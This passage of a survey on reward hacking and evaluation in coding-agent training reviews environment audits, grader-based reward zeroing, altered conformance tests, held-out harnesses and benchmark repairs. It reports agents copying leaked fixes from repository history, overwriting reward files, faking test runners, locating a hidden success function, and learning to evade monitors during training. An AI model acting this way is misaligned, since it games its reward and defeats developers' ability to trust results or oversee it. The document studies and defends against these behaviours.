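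Xiaomi could do something similar by testing the finished environments with an attacker that wasn't used to clean them. In Rajan's audit, replacing Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 5.5 more than doubled the number of hackable tasks, so another attacker may hack environments that the first could not. Repeatedly attacking and repairing the environments can still close most of the gaps. According to Rajan, the loop in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate against Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%.

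### Audits and zero reward during training

The model changes during training and may discover shortcuts that the hack agent missed. Xiaomi therefore audits trajectories regularly and uses the findings to clean the environments further. For most programming tasks, a grading agent also examines all sixteen attempts together. If it confirms that an attempt relied on an external or leaked answer, it sets that attempt's reward to zero before the training program calculates the advantages.

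Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts pass, and one of those 4 copied a leaked fix. Without the correction, each pass has an advantage of 0.75. With it, the average reward falls from 4/16 to 3/16, so the other three passes have an advantage of about 0.81. The copy has an advantage of about −0.19, the same as a failed attempt, so training now discourages it.

If the copy was the only pass, all sixteen rewards become zero and the group has no effect on the model. Training no longer reinforces copying on that task, but to discourage it, the developer would have to give a confirmed hack a lower reward than an ordinary failure.

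For both models that Xiaomi trained, less than 2% of attempts had confirmed hacks throughout training. If that percentage is of all the roughly 25,000 attempts in a training step, up to 500 attempts per step could have had confirmed hacks.

The true share could be higher, because Xiaomi counts only the hacks that its grader detects and confirms. The grader may miss new routes to the answer. The rule for resetting rewards also covers only external and leaked answers, so an agent that wrote its own lookup table might not be counted. Xiaomi doesn't report the grader's detection rate, but if it caught half of all hacks with no false positives, a detected share of 2% would mean a true share of 4%. If it caught one in ten, the true share would be 20%.

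The grader's mistakes also affect what the model learns. The grader gives no reward for hacks it detects but full reward for those it misses, so training can favour hacks that are harder to detect. Rajan cites two studies in which models evaded monitors during reinforcement learning. A low share of detected hacks is therefore evidence that hacking is rare only if the grader can still detect the hacks the model learns during training.

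All of these figures come from Xiaomi, which built the model, the environments and the grader. The model's scores also rose in harnesses kept out of training, which suggests it gained some general skill but does not show how often it hacked. We cannot tell which safeguard did most to keep the share low. Before reinforcement learning, Xiaomi had also trained the model on examples in which it recognized an attempted hack and returned to the task.

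Xiaomi compared training with and without the online grader, which also ranks passing patches by quality. Models trained with the grader tended to write smaller, more precise patches. Without it, they increasingly added code that hid errors, relaxed input checks, or changed settings to suit the evaluation. Such code can help a patch pass without using a leaked answer, so a count of leaked answers would miss it.

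### Changing public tests so that stored answers fail

Cleaning an environment can't stop a model from remembering test results it saw in training. This is a particular problem with conformance suites, which are public collections of tests that check whether a program follows a published standard.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents a benchmark of 69 tasks in which an agent extends the same program over 5 to 15 steps. One task is to write a program that processes transactions on the Ethereum blockchain and to update it for 14 successive versions of Ethereum's rules. The standard tests and their expected results are public.

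The verifier therefore also runs altered versions of the tests, with different account balances and computation limits. These changes alter the answers, so a program that only stored the published results will fail, but one that follows the rules can calculate the new answers as easily as the original ones.

For tasks that ask the agent to make a program faster, the verifier creates its inputs at grading time and uses separate inputs to check correctness and speed. An early version repeated its inputs, so a patch that stored earlier outputs appeared to make an encryption function 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The verifier now changes the input on every timed call.

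Zeng and colleagues found this weakness by attacking their own verifiers. In another attack, a program left running in the background overwrote the reward file. In a third, a fake testing program reported that every test had passed. The developers moved the score to a channel the agent cannot write to and made sure their own testing program ran instead of the agent's. They checked each repair against both the attack and the reference solution, the same two conditions Rajan applies to a single test.

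Altered tests cannot detect when an agent reproduces a public program's source code from memory, because correct code passes whether the agent recalled it or worked it out. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such recall.

One task, which asks the agent to speed up a text-processing library, was checked for copied code. A median of 9% of the lines the agent added appeared word for word in the original project, and the maximum was 21%. Some of these were ordinary lines that would match by chance. The agents therefore seem to have written most of the code themselves, though this check would miss copied code whose names or formatting had been changed.

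### Why one verifier is not enough

Each method described so far misses something that another can catch. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, makes a general case for combining them. It argues that a verifier must be efficient enough to use at scale, reflect what the user wants, and remain reliable when a model tries to exploit it.

Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only a small part of what a user wants. A language model can judge more of it and is also easy to run at scale, but a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Human experts can judge most of what a user wants and are hard to exploit, but they can't grade thousands of attempts in every training step. The Qwen team concludes that developers should combine verifiers and keep improving them as the model improves.

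The team goes further and calls reward hacking an inevitable result of sustained training on an imperfect measure. It cites Rice's theorem to argue that perfect verification is unrealistic. The theorem implies that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves as intended. But a developer can still prove that a particular program is correct. The team's training experiments are better evidence for its practical advice than the theorem is.

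The team first removed later commits from its training environments and disabled the network for tasks that did not need it, then reviewed how agents behaved. Attempts that searched the repository's history passed slightly less often than average (56.6% against 60.0%), which suggests that the cleaning had removed most of the benefit of doing so. Attempts that retrieved a published solution made up 4.3% of the total, but 72.3% of them passed, so the cleaning had not removed the reward for this shortcut.

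The team then trained a model with a monitor that examined each attempt's commands, network use and file changes, and penalized suspicious behaviour. A reviewing agent regularly searched recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list. The table compares this model with one trained without the monitor, using averages over three SWE-bench variants. The last row is the sum of the other two.

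| Share of attempts | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the total would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, even though over 40% of its passes involved a detected shortcut.

The rise from 40.2% to 60.5% probably overstates the improvement in skill. The first model might have solved some tasks without the shortcuts it took, as Opus 4.8 did in Cursor's sealed runs. The monitor that shaped the second model's training also measured the result, so any shortcut missing from its list would count as an honest pass. Testing both models in sealed runs would give a better comparison.

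### When stricter tests reject correct work

A verified repair can still reject correct patches. Suppose the developer who fixed the leap-year function also added a particular error message for negative years, which the issue never mentioned. A test for that message passes on the reference fix and fails on the patch with the lookup table, so it meets both of Rajan's conditions. But it would also fail a correct patch that didn't change how the function handles negative years.

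The two conditions check a test against one correct solution and one wrong one. To find an unfair test, a developer needs other, independently written correct solutions. Xiaomi's four attempts per task can supply them if the auditor recognizes when a patch that failed the test is correct.

Unfair tests can do as much damage in training as weak ones. Suppose 8 of 16 attempts are correct, but only one happens to include an error message that the test requires and the task never mentions. That attempt gets an advantage of 0.94, while the other seven correct attempts get −0.06, the same as the wrong ones. Training then encourages the model to add details that nobody asked for. If no attempt includes the message, the compute used on all sixteen is wasted.

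A task that no agent solves may be broken rather than hard. The Qwen team found that tasks with no successful attempts were much more likely to have unclear instructions or mismatched tests. After the team filtered out poor tasks, a model trained on the rest improved more on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro and did about as well on SWE-bench Verified.

How strict a verifier should be also depends on how the developer uses it. When a developer selects successful attempts for a model to imitate, rejecting some good ones matters little if plenty remain. The Qwen team tested this on tasks that required building a whole program, and found that an evaluating agent picked better examples than random selection did, though the ones it discarded were still useful. A model trained on 9,139 attempts that the agent had rated highly scored 23.5, compared with 21.6 for a model trained on a random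 sample of the same size. Training for longer on all 19,050 attempts produced a score of 24.8.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns little from a grader that gives every attempt a low score, because the scores barely differ. More detailed instructions do not necessarily make a grader more accurate. The Qwen team's evaluator improved on most measures over four revisions of its instructions, then got worse when a fifth revision added many more rules.

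Some hardening procedures try to keep verifiers from becoming too strict. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, a reviewing model must block any change that demands more precision than the task defines. It may approve a change that relaxes an overly broad restriction so that legitimate solutions can pass.

Zeng and colleagues tried to design their tasks to avoid the problem. They based the instructions and the verifier for each step on the same source, such as a published standard, and tested programs mainly through their external interfaces, so that developers could organize the code differently. Experienced software engineers reviewed every task twice. Even so, Zeng and colleagues warn that some of their verifiers may reject correct behaviour.

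## Testing agents in harnesses and environments kept out of training

Even a fair and complete set of tests only shows whether an agent solved a task in the setting where it worked. For example, an agent might train in a harness whose editing tool takes line numbers and whose test tool ends each report with a list of failures. The agent may learn how to trace a bug to its cause, but it may also learn a routine that depends on those two tools. New tests for the old tasks can't show which it learned, because the agent still has the same tools. If the developer moves the agent to a harness with only a command line, skill at tracing bugs should still help, but the routine will fail.

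### New levels of the same game

Researchers studied this problem in video games before language-model agents became common. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) introduced a game called CoinRun. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. A program generates each level from a number called a seed, so researchers can train an agent on some seeds and test it on others.

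*Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained agents on 500 levels of a game and tested them on an unlimited supply of new ones. It also trained an agent on unlimited levels and used that agent's score as the standard to aim for. The difference shows how much the other agents lost by training on only 500 levels. The game is simple enough that an agent can learn to play almost any level well if it trains on enough of them, so a low score on new levels suggests that the agent had too few training levels, not that the game was too hard for it.

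CoinRun's new levels have the same goal and controls as its training levels. Testing an agent on them can reveal that it has memorized the training levels, but gives little evidence about whether it could play a different game.

### Outside the family of training environments

In *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, Du, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents at both distances. They had a model turn programming problems into environments where the agent calls tools instead of writing code. In one environment, the agent must search a hidden sorted list for the number closest to a target. It can ask for the target and the list's length, look up one number at a time, and submit an answer, which earns a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. After filtering, CodeGym had about 13,000 environments.

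The researchers kept 500 environments out of training. They also tested the models on existing benchmarks unrelated to CodeGym, including customer requests to an airline and a shop, household tasks described in text, and logic puzzles. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

| Training in CodeGym | New CodeGym environments (%) | Outside benchmarks, average (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
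| None | 30.1 | 42.3 |
| Imitating known solutions | 65.6 | 41.3 |
| Imitating a stronger model | 75.0 | 47.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.0 | 49.6 |

The model trained to imitate known solutions gained 35.5 points on the 500 held-out CodeGym environments but lost one point on the outside benchmarks. If the researchers had tested it only on the held-out environments, it would have looked like a great success. The same process had produced those environments and the training environments, much as one program produces all of CoinRun's levels.

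Reinforcement learning raised the model's score by 50.9 points inside CodeGym and 7.3 points outside it. Training a model to imitate a stronger one raised its score outside CodeGym by 5.6 points. The imitating model learned from 10,000 examples, while reinforcement learning used about 410,000 attempts (4,096 per step for about 100 steps). Du and colleagues conclude that agents need to learn actively to generalize, but the comparison doesn't show whether the small 1.7-point advantage outside CodeGym came from the method or from the much larger amount of practice.

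Outside the training environment, the gains were largest on tasks that also require many steps. Qwen2.5-32B improved by 14.0 points on the household tasks and 13.0 on the shop's customer requests, but only 1.2 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The household result comes from a sample of 50 problems, so the 14-point gain amounts to seven more problems solved.

QwQ-32B, a model trained for long reasoning, improved at using tools but lost 3.3 points on the logic puzzles. Du and colleagues report that larger models benefited more, which is true up to 32 billion parameters. The 72-billion-parameter model gained 4.1 points on average, less than the 14-billion-parameter model's 4.6, though it trained for half as many steps.

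*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents did better in unfamiliar environments after training in ones that gave them rich information and required complex planning. Adding small amounts of irrelevant material to what the agents saw during training also helped consistently. One plausible reason is that the added material varies the layout, so agents can't rely on a fixed one.

### The same tasks in another harness

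In CodeGym's outside tests, the tasks and tools changed together. A developer can measure how much an agent depends on its tools by changing only the harness and keeping the tasks and tests the same. The effect can be large even before reinforcement learning. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that the open model Qwen3.5-9B solved 60.6% of SWE-bench Verified in the mini-swe-agent harness but only 36.4% in one of Xiaomi's harnesses.

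Xiaomi trained its models in its own small harness variants instead of commercial harnesses such as Codex, because those give the model many instructions that the tests do not check. An agent can ignore such instructions and still earn the full reward. The parts of commercial harnesses are also hard to change one at a time. Xiaomi's small harnesses share the same basic loop, but the developers could vary and recombine the system prompt, the set of tools and the way of managing long records.

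In one experiment, Xiaomi trained a model in four of these small harnesses and tested it on DeepSWE in those four and in three held-out ones: Codex, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent. During training, scores rose in all three held-out harnesses, and their average went from about 50% to 66%. The gap between scores in the held-out and training harnesses narrowed.

*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes new combinations of familiar harness parts from outside harnesses, which the developer did not build. Codex and Claude Code are outside harnesses, so Xiaomi's result is stronger evidence than a score in a fifth small harness would be.

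The experiment used the same benchmark, DeepSWE, in all seven harnesses, so it shows that the model's improvement didn't depend on one set of tools, but not that the model improved on other kinds of work. If a DeepSWE task exposed its answer, the leak could raise the score in every harness. Xiaomi held out the three harnesses only from reinforcement learning. It had already trained the model on examples of agents at work, and if some of those came from Codex or Claude Code, the model was already somewhat familiar with those harnesses.

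The experiment also had no single-harness control, so it doesn't show that training in four harnesses raised the held-out scores more than training in one would have. Xiaomi did train two versions of a smaller, 9-billion-parameter model, one in a single harness and one in four, but it reports held-out harness scores only for the four-harness version.

Those scores are less encouraging than the DeepSWE scores. The table compares the smaller model's average gain from reinforcement learning in the four training harnesses with its average gain in the same three held-out harnesses. Both averages are calculated from Xiaomi's individual scores.

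| Benchmark | Gain in training harnesses (points) | Gain in held-out harnesses (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| MiMo Code Bench (mini) | 7.4 | 3.9 |

The model improved in every held-out harness on every benchmark, so some of what it learned carried over. The gap between the training and held-out harnesses still widened on all three benchmarks, though only slightly on SWE-Bench Pro. On Xiaomi's own benchmark, whose tasks resemble the training tasks, only about half of the improvement carried over to the held-out harnesses.

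### How much is lost without practice in a harness

*OpenForgeRL* (2026) includes the single-harness training that Xiaomi's comparison lacks. The researchers trained two copies of a model on the same tasks, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. One copy trained only in a harness called ZeroClaw, and the other trained in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex. The researchers then tested both copies in all three harnesses.

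| Test harness | Gain after training in ZeroClaw only (points) | Gain after training in all three (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenClaw | 3.3 | 9.5 |
| Codex | 4.6 | 20.3 |

The copy trained only in ZeroClaw improved in two harnesses it had never used, but its gain in Codex was less than a quarter of that of the other copy, which had trained there. A developer who saw only the 20.3-point gain would greatly overestimate how much the model would improve in a new harness.

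The researchers credit the better results to the greater variety of tools and procedures in the three harnesses. The second copy also did better in ZeroClaw than the copy trained only there, which supports this explanation. However, the second copy had also trained in OpenClaw and Codex. The researchers would have to test both copies in a fourth harness to find out whether variety helps in an unfamiliar one.

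Simply training on a variety of harnesses may not be the best way to prepare a model for new ones. *Harness-S* (2026) trains a model to do in its usual harness what it could at first do only with help from modified versions of that harness. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way did better in Claude Code and OpenClaw than one given ordinary training on a fixed mix of harnesses, though it still scored lower in both than in its usual harness.

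A model may score lower in a new harness because the harness is harder for any model to use, rather than because the training failed to carry over. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) accounts for this by comparing models trained by reinforcement learning with one trained only by imitation, using the same hidden tests in four harnesses used in training and one unseen harness. The researchers can then compare the gain from reinforcement learning in each harness instead of raw scores.

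### What makes an environment independent

A held-out environment gives independent evidence only if no information about its tasks reached the agent beforehand and nobody used its scores to make choices during training. It must also differ from the training environments in the way that matters to the developer's claim. Running the agent in Codex can show whether a skill still works in a different harness, even if the tasks come from familiar repositories. To show that an agent can work on unfamiliar software, the developer also needs new repositories.

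*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around such differences. It studies language models that write programs to control robots, mostly in simulation. In the main set-up, the models' weights never change, but each agent can keep a library of code and written notes from one task to the next. The benchmark tests the agents in five settings, increasingly far from what they practised: the same task from a new starting position, the same task under changed conditions, new tasks in the same simulator, a different simulator, and a physical robot.

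The agents succeeded much less often when they couldn't practise the tasks they were tested on. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 68.0% of trials on a group of tasks called RoboLab when it could practise each one. In another test, it brought a library from a different simulator and explored RoboLab's scenes without knowing the tasks. It wrote a final program after receiving each instruction, and these programs succeeded in 23.6% to 36.9% of trials, depending on the library.

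### Memory that already contained the instructions

This second kind of test works only if the library does not reveal the hidden instructions. Wang and colleagues checked the libraries they planned to use and found that one contained an instruction word for word, in a note about turning on a stove. A later library matched 10 of the 40 instructions in LIBERO, a set of household tasks, and 27 of the 160 in LIBERO-PRO, a set of variations on those tasks.

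The agent had worked through the LIBERO tasks earlier, and its library of notes contained a quarter of their instructions. It could have practised those tasks during exploration while the researchers believed it didn't know them, and its later success would have looked like an ability to handle new tasks. Searching the model's training data would not have revealed the leak, because the instructions were in the agent's notes.

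For their reported results on unknown LIBERO tasks, Wang and colleagues started the agents with a library built on an earlier group of tasks instead of the contaminated one. The harness now also refuses exploration sessions that involve held-out tasks and rewrites prompts that contain hidden material. These checks have to cover each task's file name, text and formal goal, because LIBERO repeats the instruction in all three. A search for matching words can miss a note that paraphrases a task.

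In a pilot that they later dropped, Wang and colleagues tried to hide the function that reports whether an agent has succeeded. They blocked the outer version but left the inner one accessible, and two models found it within a single session. The researchers concluded that a developer has to test such a block by trying to get around it, much as Xiaomi did with its hack agent.

### Harnesses that change during training

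A harness can also carry information between environments, especially if it changes during training. In *CoHARL*, an edit to the harness could expose the hidden tests. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, writes these edits instead of the agent. It reads the agent's successful and failed attempts and may change the prompt, the tools or the loop that runs the agent.

The developers switched off access to the tests, screened each proposed edit, and read the code of the harnesses they accepted. They acknowledge that information could still reach the agent in other ways, and that their results don't prove that switching off access and screening edits are both necessary.

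All six of the screen's rejections came from a separate search in which the agent's weights did not change. The developers note that six are too few to estimate how often attempts to expose the tests would succeed in general. But the search shows that a model asked only to improve a harness may try to expose the tests.

*CoHARL* also tested its agent on tasks kept out of training. The training tasks dated from before 2026, and the 110 test tasks from after March 2026. The original model and harness solved 17.3% of the test tasks, and the trained pair solved 27.6%. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of tasks solved rose from 44.2% to 59.8% without further training.

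These results show that the trained model and its revised harness work well together on other tasks, but the developers didn't measure the model's gains in a common harness, so it's unclear how much the model itself would improve in an unfamiliar one. The developers also acknowledge that the original model may have seen some SWE-bench tasks before this training began.

Some of *CoHARL*'s other scores are less independent. In an archived run, the 32 tasks used to monitor development were also among 110 tasks monitored during the same run, so the developers treat those scores as a record of development, not as an independent test. They don't specify whether the main test used the same 110 tasks. For the main result, they used the model from the last training step and a harness ranked by its training results, so any overlap did not necessarily affect the score. But they warn that repeated validation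 can lead a team to select a harness that suits the validation tasks and works less well elsewhere.

### Shared repositories and suppliers

Two environments can also have a common source without sharing any tasks. A date split like *CoHARL*'s prevents an agent from training on the test tasks, but a bug from April 2026 may be in a repository that also supplied training tasks from 2025. The agent may then already know the project's layout and how its tests usually work. Jimenez and colleagues avoided this by taking their training tasks from 37 repositories that were not in SWE-bench.

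Benchmarks that draw on different repositories can still be constructed in the same way. Adams and colleagues found the same repository-history leak in several benchmarks, so higher scores on two of them would have been weak evidence that a model had improved.

Environment suppliers could create a similar problem. If a vendor sells training tasks to one company and helps another build a benchmark, the two sets of tasks may have similar instructions, file layouts and grading faults. A model could learn these features in training and score higher on the benchmark as a result, even if no task appeared in both. Xiaomi built many of its own programming tasks, but it also used public collections and tasks from licensed vendors. It does not name the vendors, so outsiders can't check whether any of them also helped build a benchmark. Its report contains no evidence that such links affected the scores.

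The connection is clearer when a developer builds both the training tasks and the benchmark. Xiaomi says that the internal tests for its 9-billion-parameter model follow the same task distributions as the training sets. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks in a single harness raised the model's score by 8.3 points on the internal programming benchmark, compared with 5.1 on SWE-bench Verified and 3.0 on SWE-Bench Pro.

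Some of this difference may come from the benchmarks' difficulty. Internal benchmarks also do not always show the largest gain. When Xiaomi trained the same model on office and other knowledge work, its score rose by 8.4 points on the matching internal benchmark but by 15.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public set of command-line tasks. The Terminal-Bench result is better evidence of general improvement because command-line work was not the focus of that training.

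## What human audits of tests and trajectories find

A developer learns little from a held-out environment if its tests are wrong. Engineers have spent hundreds of hours reading to find the many faulty tests in widely used benchmarks. Auditors can't read everything, so which faults they can find depends on how they choose what to read.

### Problems that a strong model kept failing

SWE-bench Verified came from a human audit. Tests in the original SWE-bench sometimes rejected correct fixes, some issues were so vague that several solutions were reasonable, and some tests failed because of a different operating system or version of Python. In 2024 OpenAI asked experienced software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500.

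OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a second audit. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, out of the benchmark's 500, that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve reliably in 64 runs. At least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

The 59% rate applies only to the 138 audited problems. These were likely to include more unfair tests than the other 362, because an unfair test is one reason a model keeps failing. If none of the other 362 had an unfair test, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 82 in 500, or 16.4%. The true rate may be higher, but it is probably much closer to 16% than to 59%.

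Reviewing only the problems that models failed also hid the opposite fault, in which solutions pass when they should not. Problems with weak tests or leaked answers are easy to pass, so most of them would have been among the 362 that nobody reviewed again.

OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some of the problems in training, which makes unfair tests more harmful. If a test requires a detail that the issue never mentions, a model can usually pass only if it has memorized the developer's fix. As models solve more of the fair problems, the remaining differences between their scores depend increasingly on memorization. OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead.

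OpenAI withdrew that recommendation about five months later, in July 2026, after auditing SWE-Bench Pro too. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This time OpenAI used an automated pipeline that read the models' attempts, the task descriptions and the failure records, and flagged likely faults. It estimated that about 30% of the tasks, roughly 220, were broken.

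Models can pass some broken tasks, or none could have scored above 70%. If both of OpenAI's figures are right, the best model passed a number of broken tasks equal to at least 10% of all the tasks. It may have guessed an unstated requirement, remembered the fix, or benefited from a weak test, and its score does not show which.

### How unfair tests differ from leaks

OpenAI sells models that compete on this benchmark, but the benchmark's maintainers also found widespread faults. Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 tasks to produce SWE-Bench Pro V2, and sorted the 480 they repaired or discarded by main fault.

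| Fault | Usual effect | Tasks repaired | Tasks discarded |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Tests require something the instructions never state | Correct work fails | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Correct work fails | 10 | 5 |
| Grading program or environment is faulty | Correct work fails | 228 | 19 |
| Instructions reveal the solution or the tests | Task is too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change | Incomplete work passes | 1 | 33 |
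| Other | Varies | 15 | 6 |

The largest group is mostly technical faults in grading. For example, the software that ran the tests could start up to 128 parallel processes for a small test file and then crash. Without that group and the miscellaneous one, 212 tasks remain, or 29% of the benchmark. This is close to OpenAI's estimate, though the two teams used different criteria.

In one task with an unfair test, the agent was to write a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, agents followed the instructions and reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". In a task with a leak, the instructions named the exact block of code to change. A third task required a cache, which stores data for reuse, but its tests were weak and accepted one that never stored anything.

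Engineers repair an unfair test by adding information to the instructions, and a leak by removing it. Neither works when a test checks an arbitrary detail of how the developer wrote the fix, because stating that detail would give away the solution. Dan and colleagues discarded such tasks.

The two faults can also cancel out in the total score. Suppose 10 of 100 tasks reject every correct patch and another 10 give away the answer. An agent that can solve half of all tasks without leaked answers will pass 40 of the 80 sound tasks and all 10 leaking ones. Its score of 50% is correct, even though a fifth of the benchmark is broken. An agent that can solve 90% would score only 82%, and one that can solve 10% would score 18%. The faults narrow the gap between strong and weak agents' scores, and a developer who checks only whether the average seems plausible would not notice.

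### How engineers repaired SWE-Bench Pro

The last of the three repair rounds combined automated and human review. First, a model compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference fix, without running anything, and flagged 161 tasks. Dan and colleagues then had four combinations of model and harness attempt every task, and a judge model decided whether the agent or the task was at fault for each failure. This second check flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first had missed.

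Some faults in tests show up only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution that fails. This may explain why the engineers who reviewed SWE-bench in 2024 left so many unfair tests in the 500 problems they approved. Models then solved far fewer problems, so they produced fewer correct patches for unfair tests to reject.

Twenty-three engineers checked the flags on all 200 tasks in 404 hours, or about two hours per task. For each flag, they recorded whether it was correct and cited the line that proved it. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks, and on 26 of those the model had wrongly flagged the instructions as leaking the solution.

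The engineers' main rule for repairing a task was that the instructions must state any behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the reference fix achieves it. They did not rewrite tests to match the instructions. To check a repair, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, wrote a solution from the new instructions alone. The team kept the repair only if this solution passed the hidden tests.

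To find an unfair test, a developer needs an independent correct solution, and this blind check supplies one. It does not show that the tests reject wrong solutions, and Rajan later got wrong patches to pass them on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

The automated flags had also missed many unfair tests. The team repaired 119 tasks by stating a missing requirement. Only 25 of these repairs came from confirmed flags, and the other 94 came from a final review of the whole set. Some of the 94 may have been precautions, but there were enough of them to suggest that a task with no flag still needs checking.

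Repairing the instructions made some tasks that had seemed too hard solvable. Dan and colleagues looked at 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Before the repair, every system they tried had failed 18 of them, and all the leading systems now solve 15, including the one about Mac applications.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

Even a patch that passes fair tests may not be good enough to use. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a study in which four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed patches for SWE-bench Verified problems. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. These three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

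The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the human-written reference fixes. They accepted each patch or requested changes, as they would in their ordinary work, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. However, they ignored the absence of new tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write them.

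The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though the projects had already adopted all of them. Standards may have changed since then, and maintainers often disagree about style. METR therefore used 68% as its baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, for instance, METR reports 50%.

This adjustment reduced the average gap between the models' test scores and their maintainer scores from 35 points to 24. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

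The baseline comes from only 47 fixes, so its 95% margin of error is about 13 points in either direction. A model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time could therefore have an adjusted score anywhere from about 42% to 62%. This uncertainty is too small to account for the whole gap, but METR's published margins of error leave it out, so they understate the uncertainty in the gap's size.

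Maintainers rejected some passing patches because the code did not solve the problem or broke other code, which better tests could catch. They rejected others because the code was wordy or did not follow the project's conventions. Patches in this second group may behave correctly, so the result does not mean that half of all passes are false passes. Rewarding such a patch is also a different mistake from rewarding a lookup table.

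METR also warns against treating the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Human developers usually revise their work after a review, while the agents had one attempt and no feedback. Better prompts might fix many of the style problems. The reviewers also lacked the automatic checks that projects normally run on new code.

The 31 failed patches, which covered 27 problems, offer a small check on OpenAI's audit. METR found only one problem where the tests had rejected a patch that the maintainers would accept. That rate is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, but OpenAI selected problems that a strong model kept failing. With only 27 problems, the true rate could be as high as 19%. The maintainers also rejected almost a third of the human fixes, so they probably rejected some working model patches that had failed only because of an unfair test.

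### How well automated reviewers agree with people

Automated review is faster than human review, but people have to correct its mistakes. *AppSci-Bench* used a text search to look for three signs of a leak: a restricted file in the agent's workspace, a reference to the evaluation data, and evaluation material in the text sent to the model. Human readers rejected all 348 alarms. A task could be used for scoring only after this check was complete and any real leaks were closed.

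The readers examined only what the search had flagged. They found that the 348 alarms were false, but the search would have missed a leak that used none of the expected words. The benchmark's design is a separate reason to expect few leaks, because the environment with the test data starts only after the agent's container has stopped.

Language models can search trajectories for meaning as well as particular words. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scan agents' trajectories for four kinds of fault, including access to the answer. People then graded a sample of these trajectories, including 333 of the 1,081 scanned for access to the answer.

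| Reviewer | Share of human-confirmed cases flagged | Share of clean trajectories left unflagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 84% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 95% |
| Either model | 75% | 80% |

The scanners found some clear cases. In one Django task, Sonnet 4.6 found the developer's fix in the repository's later history and copied it, including the comments. In CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, an agent had to run three programs and read a label from the resulting chart, but it read the label from the chart-drawing code instead.

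The scanners also made mistakes that a person who knew the benchmark would have avoided. In a customer service test, GPT-5.4 treated an order number from the simulated customer as a leaked answer. The scanners did even worse at detecting broken tools, because they often could not tell whether a difficulty was part of the task. Sonnet 4.6 caught only 17% of confirmed cases.

False alarms are a bigger problem when cheating is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 trajectories cheat. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.4 would flag 14 of them along with about 157 honest ones, so only 8% of its flags would be correct. The flags would still help a human auditor, who would find 14 cheats by reading all 171 flagged trajectories, compared with about three by reading 171 at random. But a developer who penalized every flagged trajectory in training would mostly be penalizing honest ones.

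The human grades are also imperfect. The graders could see the scanners' verdicts when they checked the final sample, which may have made them more likely to agree with the scanners. Mohl and colleagues also report reasonable disagreements about what counts as a fault, and acknowledge that people may have missed cases in long trajectories.

Other researchers report closer agreement, but from a much smaller sample. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 passing trajectories from five benchmarks. They call a pass *unearned* if the agent did not show the ability the task was meant to measure. They count it as a *violation* only if there is evidence that the agent knowingly used a shortcut that affected, or was meant to affect, its grade.

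A program first searches each trajectory for signs such as reading the repository's history. One model then judges the trajectory, and a second tries to overturn the verdict. If they disagree, a third decides. To check this procedure, two of the researchers labelled 39 trajectories themselves as legitimate, unearned or a violation. They agreed on 31, and the models' verdicts matched theirs on all 31.

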